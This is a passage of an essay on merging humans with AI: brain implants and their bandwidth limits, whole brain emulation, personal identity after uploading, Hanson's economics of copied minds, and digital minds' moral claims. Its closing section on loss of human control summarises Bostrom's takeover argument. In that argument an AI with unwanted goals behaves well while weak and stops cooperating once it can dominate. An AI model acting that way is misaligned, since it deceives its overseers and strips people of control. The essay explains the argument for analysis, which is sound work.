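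Altman wanted to link humans and machines for a different reason. In *The Merge* (2017), he called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", because he expected two species that both want to dominate the planet to come into conflict. He thought the merge had already begun, since people were taking instructions from their phones, and that it might take the form of electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot.

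He infers shared interests from shared hardware too quickly. Humans all belong to one species and still fight wars, and a person wired to an AI could have different goals from it. Merging is also unnecessary as a defence if alignment works, because the AI won't be hostile, and it seems a poor defence if alignment fails, because it connects people's brains to the hostile system.

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, is more concerned with speed. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) quote him as saying that people have "a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow, and that Neuralink's purpose is to let humans live in symbiosis with AI. Altman has since backed a rival, Merge Labs, which hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of wires. Investors valued Merge Labs at $850 million before it had fully launched, according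 to The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds*.

### What implants can do now

Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. In January 2024 a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement, and he can now move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. In his magazine story *The Merge* (not Altman's essay of the same name), Vance calls him the closest thing we have to a cyborg. Some of the threads pulled out of his brain within weeks, and engineers had to change the software to restore his control.

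That detail comes from Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*, which also compares Musk's forecasts with the results. In July 2024 he expected Neuralink to have a thousand patients by 2026, but it had 12 in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026. By late November it had worked with more than 30, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). ALS gradually destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Silverman (2026) points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the regulator has approved the trial but not the implant.

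Implants have become much faster, though. A participant in one trial typed 22 words a minute with 1.6 percent of words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). People who imagine moving their fingers can type up to 40 words a minute, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which summarises the company's own announcements. The highest figure is for a Neuralink implant that decodes attempted speech. One participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with 5.8 percent errors, according to the Russian news report *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026).

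These speeds can be converted to bits per second, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Zheng and Meister count five characters per word and about one bit per character, because readers can guess most letters in English from the ones before. Dividing words per minute by 12 therefore gives roughly the number of bits per second.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
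| Implant decoding handwriting (2021) | 18 | 1.5 |
| Implant typing (Brown University) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, imagined fingers | 40 | 3.3 |
| Implant decoding speech (2023) | 62 | 5.2 |
| Neuralink, speech, one participant | 75 | 6.3 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Recommended speed for narration | 160 | 13 |

Tesla Mag reports that healthy people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits a second in pointing tasks, and that several Neuralink participants have matched them. This is an enormous gain for somebody who can't move or speak. But it only brings patients up to the speed other people already have, and there is little sign so far that an implant can take anyone far beyond it.

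### Ten bits a second

Musk's plan assumes that slow fingers limit how fast people can express their thoughts. Zheng and Meister collected measurements of how fast people take in or act on information, and found a typical rate of about 10 bits a second, while the senses gather about a billion. They counted only differences that matter to the task, such as which key a person presses, but not how hard.

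Zheng and Meister's best evidence against Musk comes from people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. A champion looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds, put on the blindfold and solved it in about 7 more. Specifying one arrangement of the cube takes roughly 65 bits, so he took it in at 11.8 bits a second. If his fingers had been the bottleneck, looking should have taken far less time than solving, but the two took about equally long. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, a rate he could already achieve by telephone.

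The limit may be a few times higher than that. Their own table lists speech at 39 bits a second, reading at 28 to 45, and recognising objects at 30 to 50. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought unconscious processes such as walking might show much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Paradromics, an implant maker, calculates that even a crude description of the body's posture takes about 465 bits a second. The company still concludes that this work undermines the idea of implants as a means of transcendence, because on these figures the mind is slower than the body.

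An implant could record more than 10 bits a second. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes what a device can decode from what a person has chosen to express. Someone about to speak may have three words in mind and reject two of them. A device that transmitted all three would be faster, but it would no longer convey only what that person had chosen to say. Jiang leaves open whether people have a faster inner stream of plans, since all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. He is more doubtful about loading skills into the brain. A pianist's pattern of brain activity fits that pianist's hands, so someone with shorter fingers who received it would still have to practise.

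### Whether a faster link would be enough

Suppose a manager spends ten minutes on each decision an AI brings her, nine reading and thinking and one typing her answer. She makes 60 decisions in a ten-hour day. A perfect implant would remove the typing and let her make 67. An AI that worked a hundred times as fast as she does now could make 6,000 in the same day, so even with the implant she could check about one in ninety.

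Neuralink's most recent demonstration has the same limit. A man with ALS gives a task to the implant in his head, and Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI, takes over his computer and does it. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that this is a prototype tested with one participant, and that Neuralink hasn't published detailed data on its accuracy. The system could give him back a lot of independence, but a healthy person could do much the same by talking to a phone, since the AI does the work in both cases.

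Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people may need a closer fusion with machines to keep their grasp on the world. Kurzweil's version would be close enough to avoid the speed limit, because the artificial layers would do much of the thinking. But the biological brain might then contribute only a thousandth of the thought. If it still made the final decisions, the rest of the mind would have to wait for it, and an AI with no brain attached would be faster. Otherwise, the result would be hard to distinguish from an AI with a human connected to it.

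### Running a brain as software

Whole brain emulation avoids the slow link between brain and machine by replacing the brain with a computer model of it, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, add that this behaviour must have the same internal causes as in the original brain. A language model trained on your diary could imitate your style, but if you asked it about a childhood holiday the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either remember the holiday or know that it didn't.

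Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked out what this would require in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). In outline, scientists would have to do five things:

1. Preserve the brain before its fine structure decays.
2. Scan it finely enough to show synapses, the junctions between neurons.
3. Trace every neuron and connection through the images.
4. Model how each neuron and synapse behaves.
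5. Run the model on a computer, with a real or simulated body.

Preservation is probably the most advanced of the five. In 2018 a team won a prize for preserving a whole pig's brain with its connections apparently intact. Nectome, a company that grew out of this work, proposed to embalm terminally ill clients while they were still alive, and its founder said the product was "100 percent fatal". Altman signed up to have his brain digitised when he dies, according to Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*.

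Researchers usually scan a preserved brain by cutting it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photographing each one with an electron microscope. In 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the connectome, or complete wiring diagram, of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as the fly's whole brain, and 523 million synapses, about ten times as many as the fly's.

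Software does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, they have fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain about $8.6 trillion.

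Modelling is much further behind. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but it leaves out most of the chemistry that determines how strongly they affect one another. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers published their wiring in 1986. Forty years later, models of the worm reproduce some basic behaviours, and nobody has recorded all of its neurons at once. If the wiring were enough to build a complete model, somebody would probably have built one by now. However, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a lack of effort may partly explain the slow progress.

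Computers are a smaller obstacle than they used to be. Simulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons takes 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, while a leading AI chip in 2025 had at most 288 gigabytes. At the same amount of memory per neuron, a simulated human brain would fit in the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 such chips, and AI companies already run larger clusters. The chips would still have to exchange signals quickly enough, and more realistic model neurons would need more memory.

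### The virtual fly of 2026

In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed. A model based on the FlyWire connectome controlled the fly, which its promoters called a brain upload.

Critics objected that much of the lifelike behaviour came from outside the simulated brain. FlyWire maps the brain but not the nerve cord, which contains the circuits that move the legs. Eon's team chose a few brain neurons by hand, and when these became active, separate software for walking and grooming moved the body. The model neurons were also very simple, and the fly couldn't learn. By the standard of Zanichelli and colleagues, this falls well short of an emulation, because the fly didn't walk for the reasons a real fly does. It does support the more modest claim, already suggested by earlier work, that a wiring diagram with crude neurons can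 produce roughly the right signals for a few simple behaviours.

### From a fly to a person

| Brain | Neurons | Compared with a fly | Largest share mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | 1 | all |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 500 times | 0.2 percent |
| Human | about 86 billion | 620,000 times | 0.00007 percent |

If the largest volume of brain tissue mapped doubled every year from one cubic millimetre, researchers would map a whole mouse brain in about nine years and a human one in about twenty. They would still have to turn the map into a working model, which could take longer.

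Superintelligence might speed this up more than it speeds up medical research. Tracing and modelling are mostly thinking, thousands of microscopes can scan different pieces of one brain at the same time, and nobody has to wait decades to see whether a patient ages. But somebody has to build the microscopes, and nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. Images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone memorising at championship speed, day and night for a century, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. So nearly all of the scan may be irrelevant to what makes someone who they are, but no one can yet say which part matters.

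### Whether the upload would be you

Suppose that it all works, and a program wakes up with your memories. Philosophers disagree about whether you have survived.

In his 2010 paper on the intelligence explosion, Chalmers also made a case that a person could survive having their brain gradually replaced. He imagined surgeons replacing 1 percent of your brain each month with electronic parts that do the same job, until after a hundred months no biological brain is left. You would have gone on talking and working throughout, and it is hard to believe that you stopped existing in, say, month 43. Chalmers was fairly confident that people would survive this process, but much less sure that they would survive a scan that destroys the brain in one go.

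The argument from gradual replacement has a familiar weakness. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing all of them does. If replacement over a hundred months counts as survival, it is difficult to say why replacement over a hundred hours wouldn't, or over a hundred seconds, which is close to destructive scanning. Someone who is certain that destructive scanning is death can reason in the other direction and conclude that slow replacement is too.

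Copying makes the problem worse. If technicians ran the same scan on two computers, both programs would remember your childhood and expect to go home to your husband. They can't both be you, because they become two different people as soon as their experiences differ, and neither has a better claim to be you. Or suppose the scan is harmless and you get up from the table while your copy is already running. You probably wouldn't let the technicians kill you just because the copy exists. Destructive scanning also kills your body, but before the copy starts running.

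Derek Parfit used cases like these in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to argue that identity isn't what matters in survival. He imagined surgeons dividing a brain and putting each half into a different body, so that two people wake up with your memories and character. You can't be identical to both, but the outcome doesn't seem nearly as bad as ordinary death. Parfit concluded that people have reason to care about the continuation of their memories, intentions and character, whether or not the person who has them afterwards counts as the same person. On his view, an accurate upload gives you most of what you want from surviving, and having two uploads is no worse than having one.

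Susan Schneider rejects this reassurance in *Artificial You* (2019), arguing that a mind isn't a program. She holds that a person is a concrete thing that follows a continuous path through space and time. Uploading sends information to a computer elsewhere while the brain stays where it is, so the upload would be a copy at best. She also leaves open whether a silicon mind would be conscious, so people who merged with machines might end their own lives without knowing it. Her requirement of a continuous path resolves the case of the two copies, since neither would be you. It is less helpful in Chalmers's case, where electronic parts replace the brain inside the same skull.

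No experiment is likely to settle whether a person survives being uploaded. The upload would remember lying down for the scan and waking up afterwards, so it would report having survived whether or not the original person had. The report would therefore be almost no evidence of survival, though friends who had talked with the upload for a few years would find it hard to doubt.

### Why the choice would be hard to undo or refuse

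A patient can switch off an implant, but destructive scanning is irreversible because nobody can reassemble a brain from slices. If the model missed something, such as the effect of a hormone on mood, programmers could build a better one from the stored images, but that would not help the original person if Schneider is right. The first volunteers would therefore probably be people with little time left, who would risk losing a few weeks of life for an uncertain chance of survival, whereas a healthy 25-year-old would risk losing about sixty years.

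Younger people might come under pressure later. An emulation could run faster than a biological brain, and an employer could hire a thousand copies of one good engineer. Implants would put pressure on people more gradually. If implants let one law firm review contracts twice as fast, the firm could charge less, and its rivals would have to adopt them or lose clients. Courts might eventually set deadlines that assume lawyers have implants. Something similar happened with smartphones, which many banks and employers now assume people have, though no law requires them.

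Altman wrote in 2017 that the merge of humans and machines "probably cannot be stopped". Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We’re Not Ready For* (2026) observes that advocates of going beyond human limits describe the merge as both a contest and fate. But people can change the rules of a contest. Cycling bans drugs that many riders would otherwise feel obliged to take. Some riders still cheat, but the ban gives others a reason to refuse. A ban on implants might work similarly within one country, but it would be much harder to maintain if rival countries allowed them.

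Competition favours merging only as long as a human with a machine does better than the machine alone. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, strong players working with chess programs could beat programs playing alone. Chess engines are now so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. If the same happens in other work, the pressure to have an implant might last only a decade or so, and employers would then prefer the machine without the person. Merging therefore seems more likely to delay humans being overtaken than to prevent it, unless the person's own thinking also moves into software.

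### Whether merging would end the species

Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, argues that this wouldn't save humanity. Uploaded minds would have no bodies, never age, and share memories so easily that they would merge with one another. Torres would classify them as a new species, "digital posthumans". Truthdig accuses Altman of believing that humanity can avoid extinction only by going extinct.

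People who could share their memories would not necessarily form a hive mind. They might still keep most of their memories private, just as few people who keep a diary publish it. Truthdig also overstates Altman's position when it attributes to him the view that AI and merged humans will enslave everyone who refuses to merge. He said that without a merge, either humans would enslave AI or AI would enslave humans. He told The New Yorker in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded, but called that the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them, although Torres suspects that he was trying to calm people worried about their jobs.

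Torres makes a stronger point in asking who would get to merge and who would own the computers. An uploaded person would depend completely on whoever runs the hardware, who could pause, copy or delete them. Torres is sure that billionaires would keep uploading for themselves, which is a guess about their motives, but even a generous owner would have this power over uploaded people.

Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to go beyond their biological limits, reply that we should protect people and the things they care about rather than the species, because a genome has no interests of its own. Kurzweil adds that humans are the species that tries to exceed its limits, so those who merge with machines would be acting in a very human way. If everyone alive freely chose to upload and survived it, *Homo sapiens* would disappear without anyone dying. It would be strange to equate that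 with an asteroid killing everyone. The transhumanist reply differs from successionism, the view that replacing humanity with worthy artificial successors would be acceptable or good, because it requires the people themselves to continue.

The reply is weakest on that requirement. If uploading doesn't preserve the person, everyone who freely chose it would die, and the programs left running would remember the procedure as a success.

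## How a society of copied minds would work

Whether or not an upload would be the original person, it could do that person's job, and its owner could copy it like any other file. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) uses mostly ordinary economics to work out what would follow. "Em" is short for a whole brain emulation. He assumes that engineers can scan brains and run them cheaply, that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them beyond a few small tweaks, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated.

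### Why wages fall to the price of a computer

Human workers can earn far more than it costs to keep them alive, partly because a new worker takes about twenty years to raise. An employer who needs another human accountant this month has to outbid other employers, but one who uses ems only has to copy an existing accountant and rent another computer to run the copy.

Suppose a human accountant earns $40 an hour, and a computer that runs an em at human speed rents for $2 an hour, including electricity and cooling. Whoever owns the first em accountant can charge nearly $40 an hour and keep nearly $38. Other owners notice the profit and make more copies, which pushes the price down. The table assumes that clients spend the same total on accounting whatever the hourly price.

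| Accountants | Hourly wage | Left after renting the computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $40 | $38 |
| 2 million | $20 | $18 |
| 10 million | $4 | $2 |
| 20 million | $2 | nothing |

Beyond 20 million accountants, another copy would lose money. If lower prices made clients want far more accounting, it would take more copies to bring the wage down to $2 an hour, but the wage would still end there as long as manufacturers could supply the computers at that price. If the rent later fell to $1, the wage would fall to $1 too. Human accountants who need $10 an hour to live on would have to leave the profession once there were more than 4 million accountants.

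Hanson expects wages to settle within about a factor of four of the hardware cost once about 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs. In the example, that means at most $8. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of the book, Bayesian Investor asks whether wages would be 1 percent or 50 percent above subsistence, and thinks Hanson hints at 50. An em that earns 1 percent more than its computer costs can pay for 36 seconds of free time for every hour it works. At 50 percent, it gets half an hour.

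Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan dislikes much of the book but accepts its prediction about wages. The idea that population growth pushes wages down to subsistence goes back to Thomas Malthus. Caplan wrote on Econlib that this idea has been a colossal failure for biological humans, but that it "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software.

The $2 is a guess, and a lot depends on it. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) makes the common assumption that a brain does about 10^15 operations a second, roughly what one leading AI chip can do. But judging by the memory that simulated neurons need today, simulating a human brain would take at least 4,500 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, an em accountant would cost at least $9,000 an hour, too much for anyone to hire one.

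### A thousand originals

The best tax lawyer in a city can work only so many hours, so the hundredth best still has clients. If a million copies of the best one can work at once, and each costs no more to run than the others, clients have no reason to hire the hundredth best. Hanson therefore expects most wages to go to about 1,000 "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one person. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* puts the size of a clan at billions or even trillions of copies.

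Hanson thinks these thousand people would be about as exceptional as Olympic gold medallists or heads of state. He also expects them to be smart, conscientious and agreeable, and more often married and religious than people today, because people with these traits tend to be more productive. They would be workaholics, working perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it.

Caplan thinks this undermines the rest of the book. In another Econlib post (2016), he asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson often reasons that ems would do something because humans do it, and that reasoning fails if the ems are copied from a tiny and very odd sample of humans. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It), Caplan calls it silly to discuss ems' love lives and religion.

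Caplan seems right about the method. A thousand people out of eight billion is one in eight million, and at that extreme, employers could find combinations of traits that are very rare in ordinary life. Even if married people are more productive on average, the most productive person in eight million may not be married. Hanson's partial answer is that brains are so complicated that ems would be unlikely to lose any big human capacity completely. He instead expects them to have weaker inclinations towards art, sex and parenting.

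### Cities, teams and copies that last an hour

Running an em twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, and Hanson thinks this is true for speeds up to about a million times human speed. He expects a typical working em to run at a thousand times human speed, so it would live a year in less than nine hours. Each hour of the em's work would cost the same as at human speed. In the example above, running the em for one hour of clock time would cost $2,000 and produce a thousand hours of work. Managers and programmers would run faster than most ems because they have more to coordinate, and speed would become a mark of class.

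Fast minds have to live close together. At a thousand times human speed, two ems more than about 15 kilometres apart would notice a delay in conversation, because signals can't travel faster than light. A delivery that takes half an hour to cross town would feel like three weeks. So most ems would crowd into a few very dense cities, where pipes that bring in icy slurry for cooling and take out nearly boiling water fill about half the space. The ems would hardly notice, because they would work and relax in virtual offices and magnificent virtual houses.

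Employers would usually copy whole teams, since people who already work well together are worth more than strangers. In jobs that need huge numbers of workers, the members of a team would start together, socialise mostly with one another and retire or end together.

Short-lived copies, which Hanson calls spurs, would do most of the work. An em copies itself at the start of the working day, and the copy does a task that often takes about an hour of its own time, then retires or is deleted. An ordinary em who works twelve hours out of 24 also needs a computer for the other twelve, so it has to earn at least $4 for each hour worked. A spur that never rests can do the work for about $2. Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever a spur learned is lost.

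Spurs could also do things that no human can. Suppose one em wants to convince another of something without revealing a secret. Each puts a spur into a sealed computer, where the first spur tells the second everything. Only a yes or no comes out, and both spurs end. The second em then knows whether the secret would have convinced it, without learning the secret itself.

Hanson thinks ems would regard the end of a spur as choosing to forget part of their lives, not as death. This view has some basis, since some sedatives wipe out an hour of memory and few patients mourn it. But employers would avoid copying people who objected to being deleted, so the ems' acceptance would be poor evidence that deletion is harmless.

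### Growth, and the retired humans

Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks, mainly because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. He bases the figure on how quickly factories today could produce their own weight in goods, and on the three past growth modes, which are weak evidence for it. In the wage example, a computer that costs $20,000 and rents for $2 an hour takes almost fourteen months to earn back its price, so an economy made of such computers couldn't double in a month. To double that fast, computers would have to cost about a fourteenth as much for the same rent.

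He also guesses from past eras that the age of em might last only a year or two before something else replaced it. An em running at a thousand times human speed would experience that as one or two thousand years. He thinks its mind would become too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of experience, and it would have to retire. Retirement could be cheap, because the $2 computer would cost about $18 a year at a thousandth of human speed. But at that speed, the retiree would experience less than a day before the era ended.

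Biological humans would earn no wages. They would live on investments, and their share of the world's wealth would shrink while the total they owned grew quickly. A $10,000 investment that kept pace with an economy doubling every month would be worth about $41 million after a year, if prices stayed the same. Someone with no savings would still have nothing. Hanson advises people to own assets and not to rely on wages.

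He compares these humans to today's pensioners, whom workers rarely kill or rob. The comparison is a bit too comforting, because most workers expect to be old one day and many have parents who are pensioners, whereas no em would expect to become biological again.

### What holds without human brains

Much of this needs only a capable mind that is cheap to copy.

| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
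| Wages near hardware cost | Cheap copying, and several competing suppliers |
| A few originals do most of the work | Cheap copying |
| Workers made for one task, then deleted | Cheap copying, and owners willing to delete |
| Many speeds | Hardware cost roughly proportional to speed |
| Marriage, religion, loyalty to a clan | Human brains |
| Retirement after a few centuries | Minds that stiffen with age and that nobody can refresh |
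| Gratitude towards biological humans | Human feelings |

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the wage argument without relying on emulations. Computing power routinely doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be very difficult. If AI workers multiply much faster than the other resources they need, such as railways, each extra worker adds less, and wages fall. The conclusion is weaker if those resources can grow almost as fast. The argument also requires competing suppliers, because if only one or two companies own the best model, they can keep its price well above the cost of the hardware.

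AI that starts up for one programming task and shuts down afterwards already resembles a spur, except that nobody knows whether it experiences anything.

### AI came first

Hanson assumed that when ems (emulated human brains) arrived, other AI would be less than halfway to human abilities, and that the em economy would double many times before other AI caught up with humans. This now looks wrong, because AI does much of the programming at the companies that build it, while nobody has fully emulated a worm.

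If AI is cheaper to run than ems, it would take their jobs, as ems were expected to take humans' jobs. Suppose an AI model can do the accounts with ten cents' worth of computing, while an em needs $2 worth. The em couldn't earn enough to pay for its computing, and nobody would copy it except for sentimental reasons.

Hanson has nevertheless become more confident. In the book, he gave at least a 5 percent chance that his analysis would be a useful guide to what happens. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he raised this to 80 percent and offered to bet at even odds. He argued that the scenario would stay relevant even if ems collected only 10 percent of world income. His claim counts from the time when ems become as cheap as the median human worker, so the early arrival of AI doesn't directly refute it, but it does make the 10 percent much harder to reach. Hanson presented the idea again at a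 meeting in Puerto Rico (*The Age of EM*, 2026).

Caplan thinks ems and other AI would differ only modestly in practice, because employers would choose such robot-like people to copy. If he is right, it matters less which arrives first, and the economic half of the book may describe AI fairly well even if the chapters on how ems live don't apply to anyone.

### Competition against enjoyment

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considered where such competition could lead. Some minds spend part of their time on things they value for their own sake, such as music, jokes and friendship. Others spend all their time earning money and copying themselves. If nothing restrains them, the second kind multiplies faster, and after enough generations nearly all minds are of that kind.

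Bostrom suggested that evolution might not preserve enjoyment in digital minds, even though it produced humans who enjoy many things. He argued that much of human play may have evolved as a display. A good dancer or a funny speaker shows possible mates and allies that he is healthy and clever, and they believe it because the display is hard to fake. Digital minds could prove their quality more easily, for instance by letting others inspect their code. Bostrom also imagined minds handing over one mental function after another to specialised programs, until the world is full of clever activity but has nobody left to enjoy it.

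He proposed coordination, ultimately through a "singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could tax or forbid pure replicators. A partial agreement might fail because those who stayed outside it would grow faster than those inside.

Secure property might be enough without a world authority. Carl Shulman argued in a 2012 blog post, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, that caring about happiness is only a small disadvantage in such a race. A patient mind that wants a happy future can invest everything now and enjoy itself after the growth has stopped.

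Even an impatient mind might not lose much. The sun gives out about 19 trillion times as much power as human civilisation uses, so growth within the solar system has room for only about 44 doublings. Suppose one owner reinvests everything while another spends 10 percent of its income on enjoyment and so grows 10 percent more slowly. By the time the first has doubled its property 44 times, it owns about 21 times as much as the second. If the second spends only 1 percent on enjoyment, it ends up with about three quarters as much as the first.

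But this helps only minds that own property, and only while others respect their ownership. An em living on wages 1 percent above its rent can't take a tenth of its time off, because an employer would replace it with a copy that took no time off. The right owners must also have the property before the race begins, since there would be little time to redistribute it afterwards.

### Minds with stronger claims than ours

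Some of the minds that win such a competition could be far happier than any human. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary". The philosopher Robert Nozick had imagined such beings in the 1970s, calling them "utility monsters", as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total happiness. If a utility monster gains more happiness from every resource than anyone else would, utilitarians apparently have to give it everything.

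Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds could come to have such claims. Some depend on digital minds needing fewer resources than humans. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Faster minds could also fit many years of experience into one calendar year.

How well a digital mind's life goes also depends on how designers build it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that human pain may be more intense than human pleasure because a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing in seconds, while no single meal or sexual encounter adds as much to those chances. Designers wouldn't have to copy that imbalance. They could also build minds whose wishes are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist, though many people would doubt that satisfying it does anyone any good.

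The first item on the list is the ability to reproduce quickly. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, objects that this confuses the claims of a group with the claims of each member, since a billion ordinary minds may together outweigh humanity although none of them is a super-beneficiary. The objection is right, and it matters to anyone who thinks that many small claims don't add up to a large one. It would matter less to a government planning its budget, because the money would run out in either case.

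Suppose a country pays a basic income of $20,000 a year to each of its 100 million people. If 10 billion digital minds qualify on equal terms and the budget stays the same, each person or mind gets about $198. That may be enough for a mind that costs $100 a year to run, but no human could live on it. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the country would have to favour humans or limit copying. Limits on having children would seriously intrude on human parents, but Shulman and Bostrom think humans would accept some limits if anybody could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste.

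Elections have the same weakness. In a country with 10 million voters, one rich em could win by making 10 million copies of itself the night before the vote. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that whoever makes copies might have to share their vote among them. This works well against copies made to win an election, but it is harsher on copies that go on to lead separate lives for decades, because each would have only a ten-millionth of a vote, while a human child eventually gets a whole one.

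Hanson also thinks one vote per em would work badly, and prefers votes weighted by speed. Under that rule, a thousand ems at human speed have as many votes as one em a thousand times as fast, so nobody gains votes by running many slow copies instead of one fast one. But speed costs money, so the rule comes close to selling votes to whoever can pay for the most hardware.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent. A utilitarian would consider this almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans could also do very well, because the economy would be so much larger. Their share would equal the whole of today's output once the economy had grown 10,000-fold, which would take about 35 years at 30 percent annual growth. Humans would need a much larger share in the meantime.

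The bargain would be hard to keep, because humans would soon be a tiny, slow minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. They recognise that this raises its own moral question, since many people would object to engineering children to approve of their parents' privileges.

### What experts expected in 2025

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and seven professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind more narrowly than usual, as a computer system with subjective experience, and counted only those that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a human. The median estimates were a 90 percent chance that such minds are possible and a 73 percent chance that anyone will ever create one.

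| Digital minds created by | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 20 percent |
| 2040 | 40 percent |
| 2050 | 50 percent |
| 2100 | 65 percent |

Respondents doubted that the first digital mind would be a brain simulation. Their median probability estimates were 15 percent for a brain simulation and 50 percent for a machine-learning system, although they considered brain simulations more likely to be capable of experience in principle. Some cited emulation's slow progress and large brain projects that had missed their goals.

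Caviola and Saad then asked respondents to suppose that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median forecast was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years and of a trillion within ten. At 10^15 operations a second each, a trillion minds would need the equivalent of a trillion of today's leading chips, or more than a hundred for every person alive. Better software could greatly reduce that number, but the forecast still requires an extraordinary expansion of computing capacity. Respondents' median forecast was that super-beneficiaries, meaning minds with over 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity, would account for 7.5 percent of digital welfare after ten years.

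Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably leans towards people who take digital minds seriously, and the differences between groups support this. The median probability of digital minds by 2040 was about 50 percent among researchers on digital minds but 15 percent among the professional forecasters. Seven forecasters are too few to settle the question, but their lower median is a reason to treat the headline estimates as high.

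Under the same supposition, respondents expected conflict over rights. Their median estimate was a 70 percent chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would persistently demand civil rights within ten years. They expected only 30 percent of citizens to support granting those rights, and 50 percent to support basic protection from harm.

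## How humans could lose control of their civilisation

Caviola and Saad asked whether people would grant civil rights to digital minds, which assumes people would still have the power to grant or refuse them. AI systems might seize power first, or a few people might seize it with AI's help. Institutions might also slowly stop needing human work and consent, so people would lose their influence without anyone taking it.

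Humans could lose control of their civilisation without dying out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes: the extinction of all humans, a collapse from which survivors can never rebuild, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but no longer have any say in where civilisation goes. Each outcome needs its own argument. For example, a disaster that killed billions might leave scattered groups who recovered.

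### Why an AI might seek power

Nick Bostrom set out the classic argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He held that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a very capable system could pursue almost any goal, including one that nobody would care about. A "goal" here is a result that the system reliably acts to bring about, whether or not it feels anything.

He then argued that very different goals lead to similar behaviour. An AI that proves theorems, one that sells shoes and one that looks for a cure for malaria would all do better if they had more computers and money, and if nobody switched them off or changed their goals. At present people control the computers and the money, and can switch the AIs off.

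An AI with an unwanted goal would have reason to behave well while it was weak, because people would correct it if it didn't. It would stop cooperating once it had a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for enough superiority to dominate the world. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence that an AI's goals are good.

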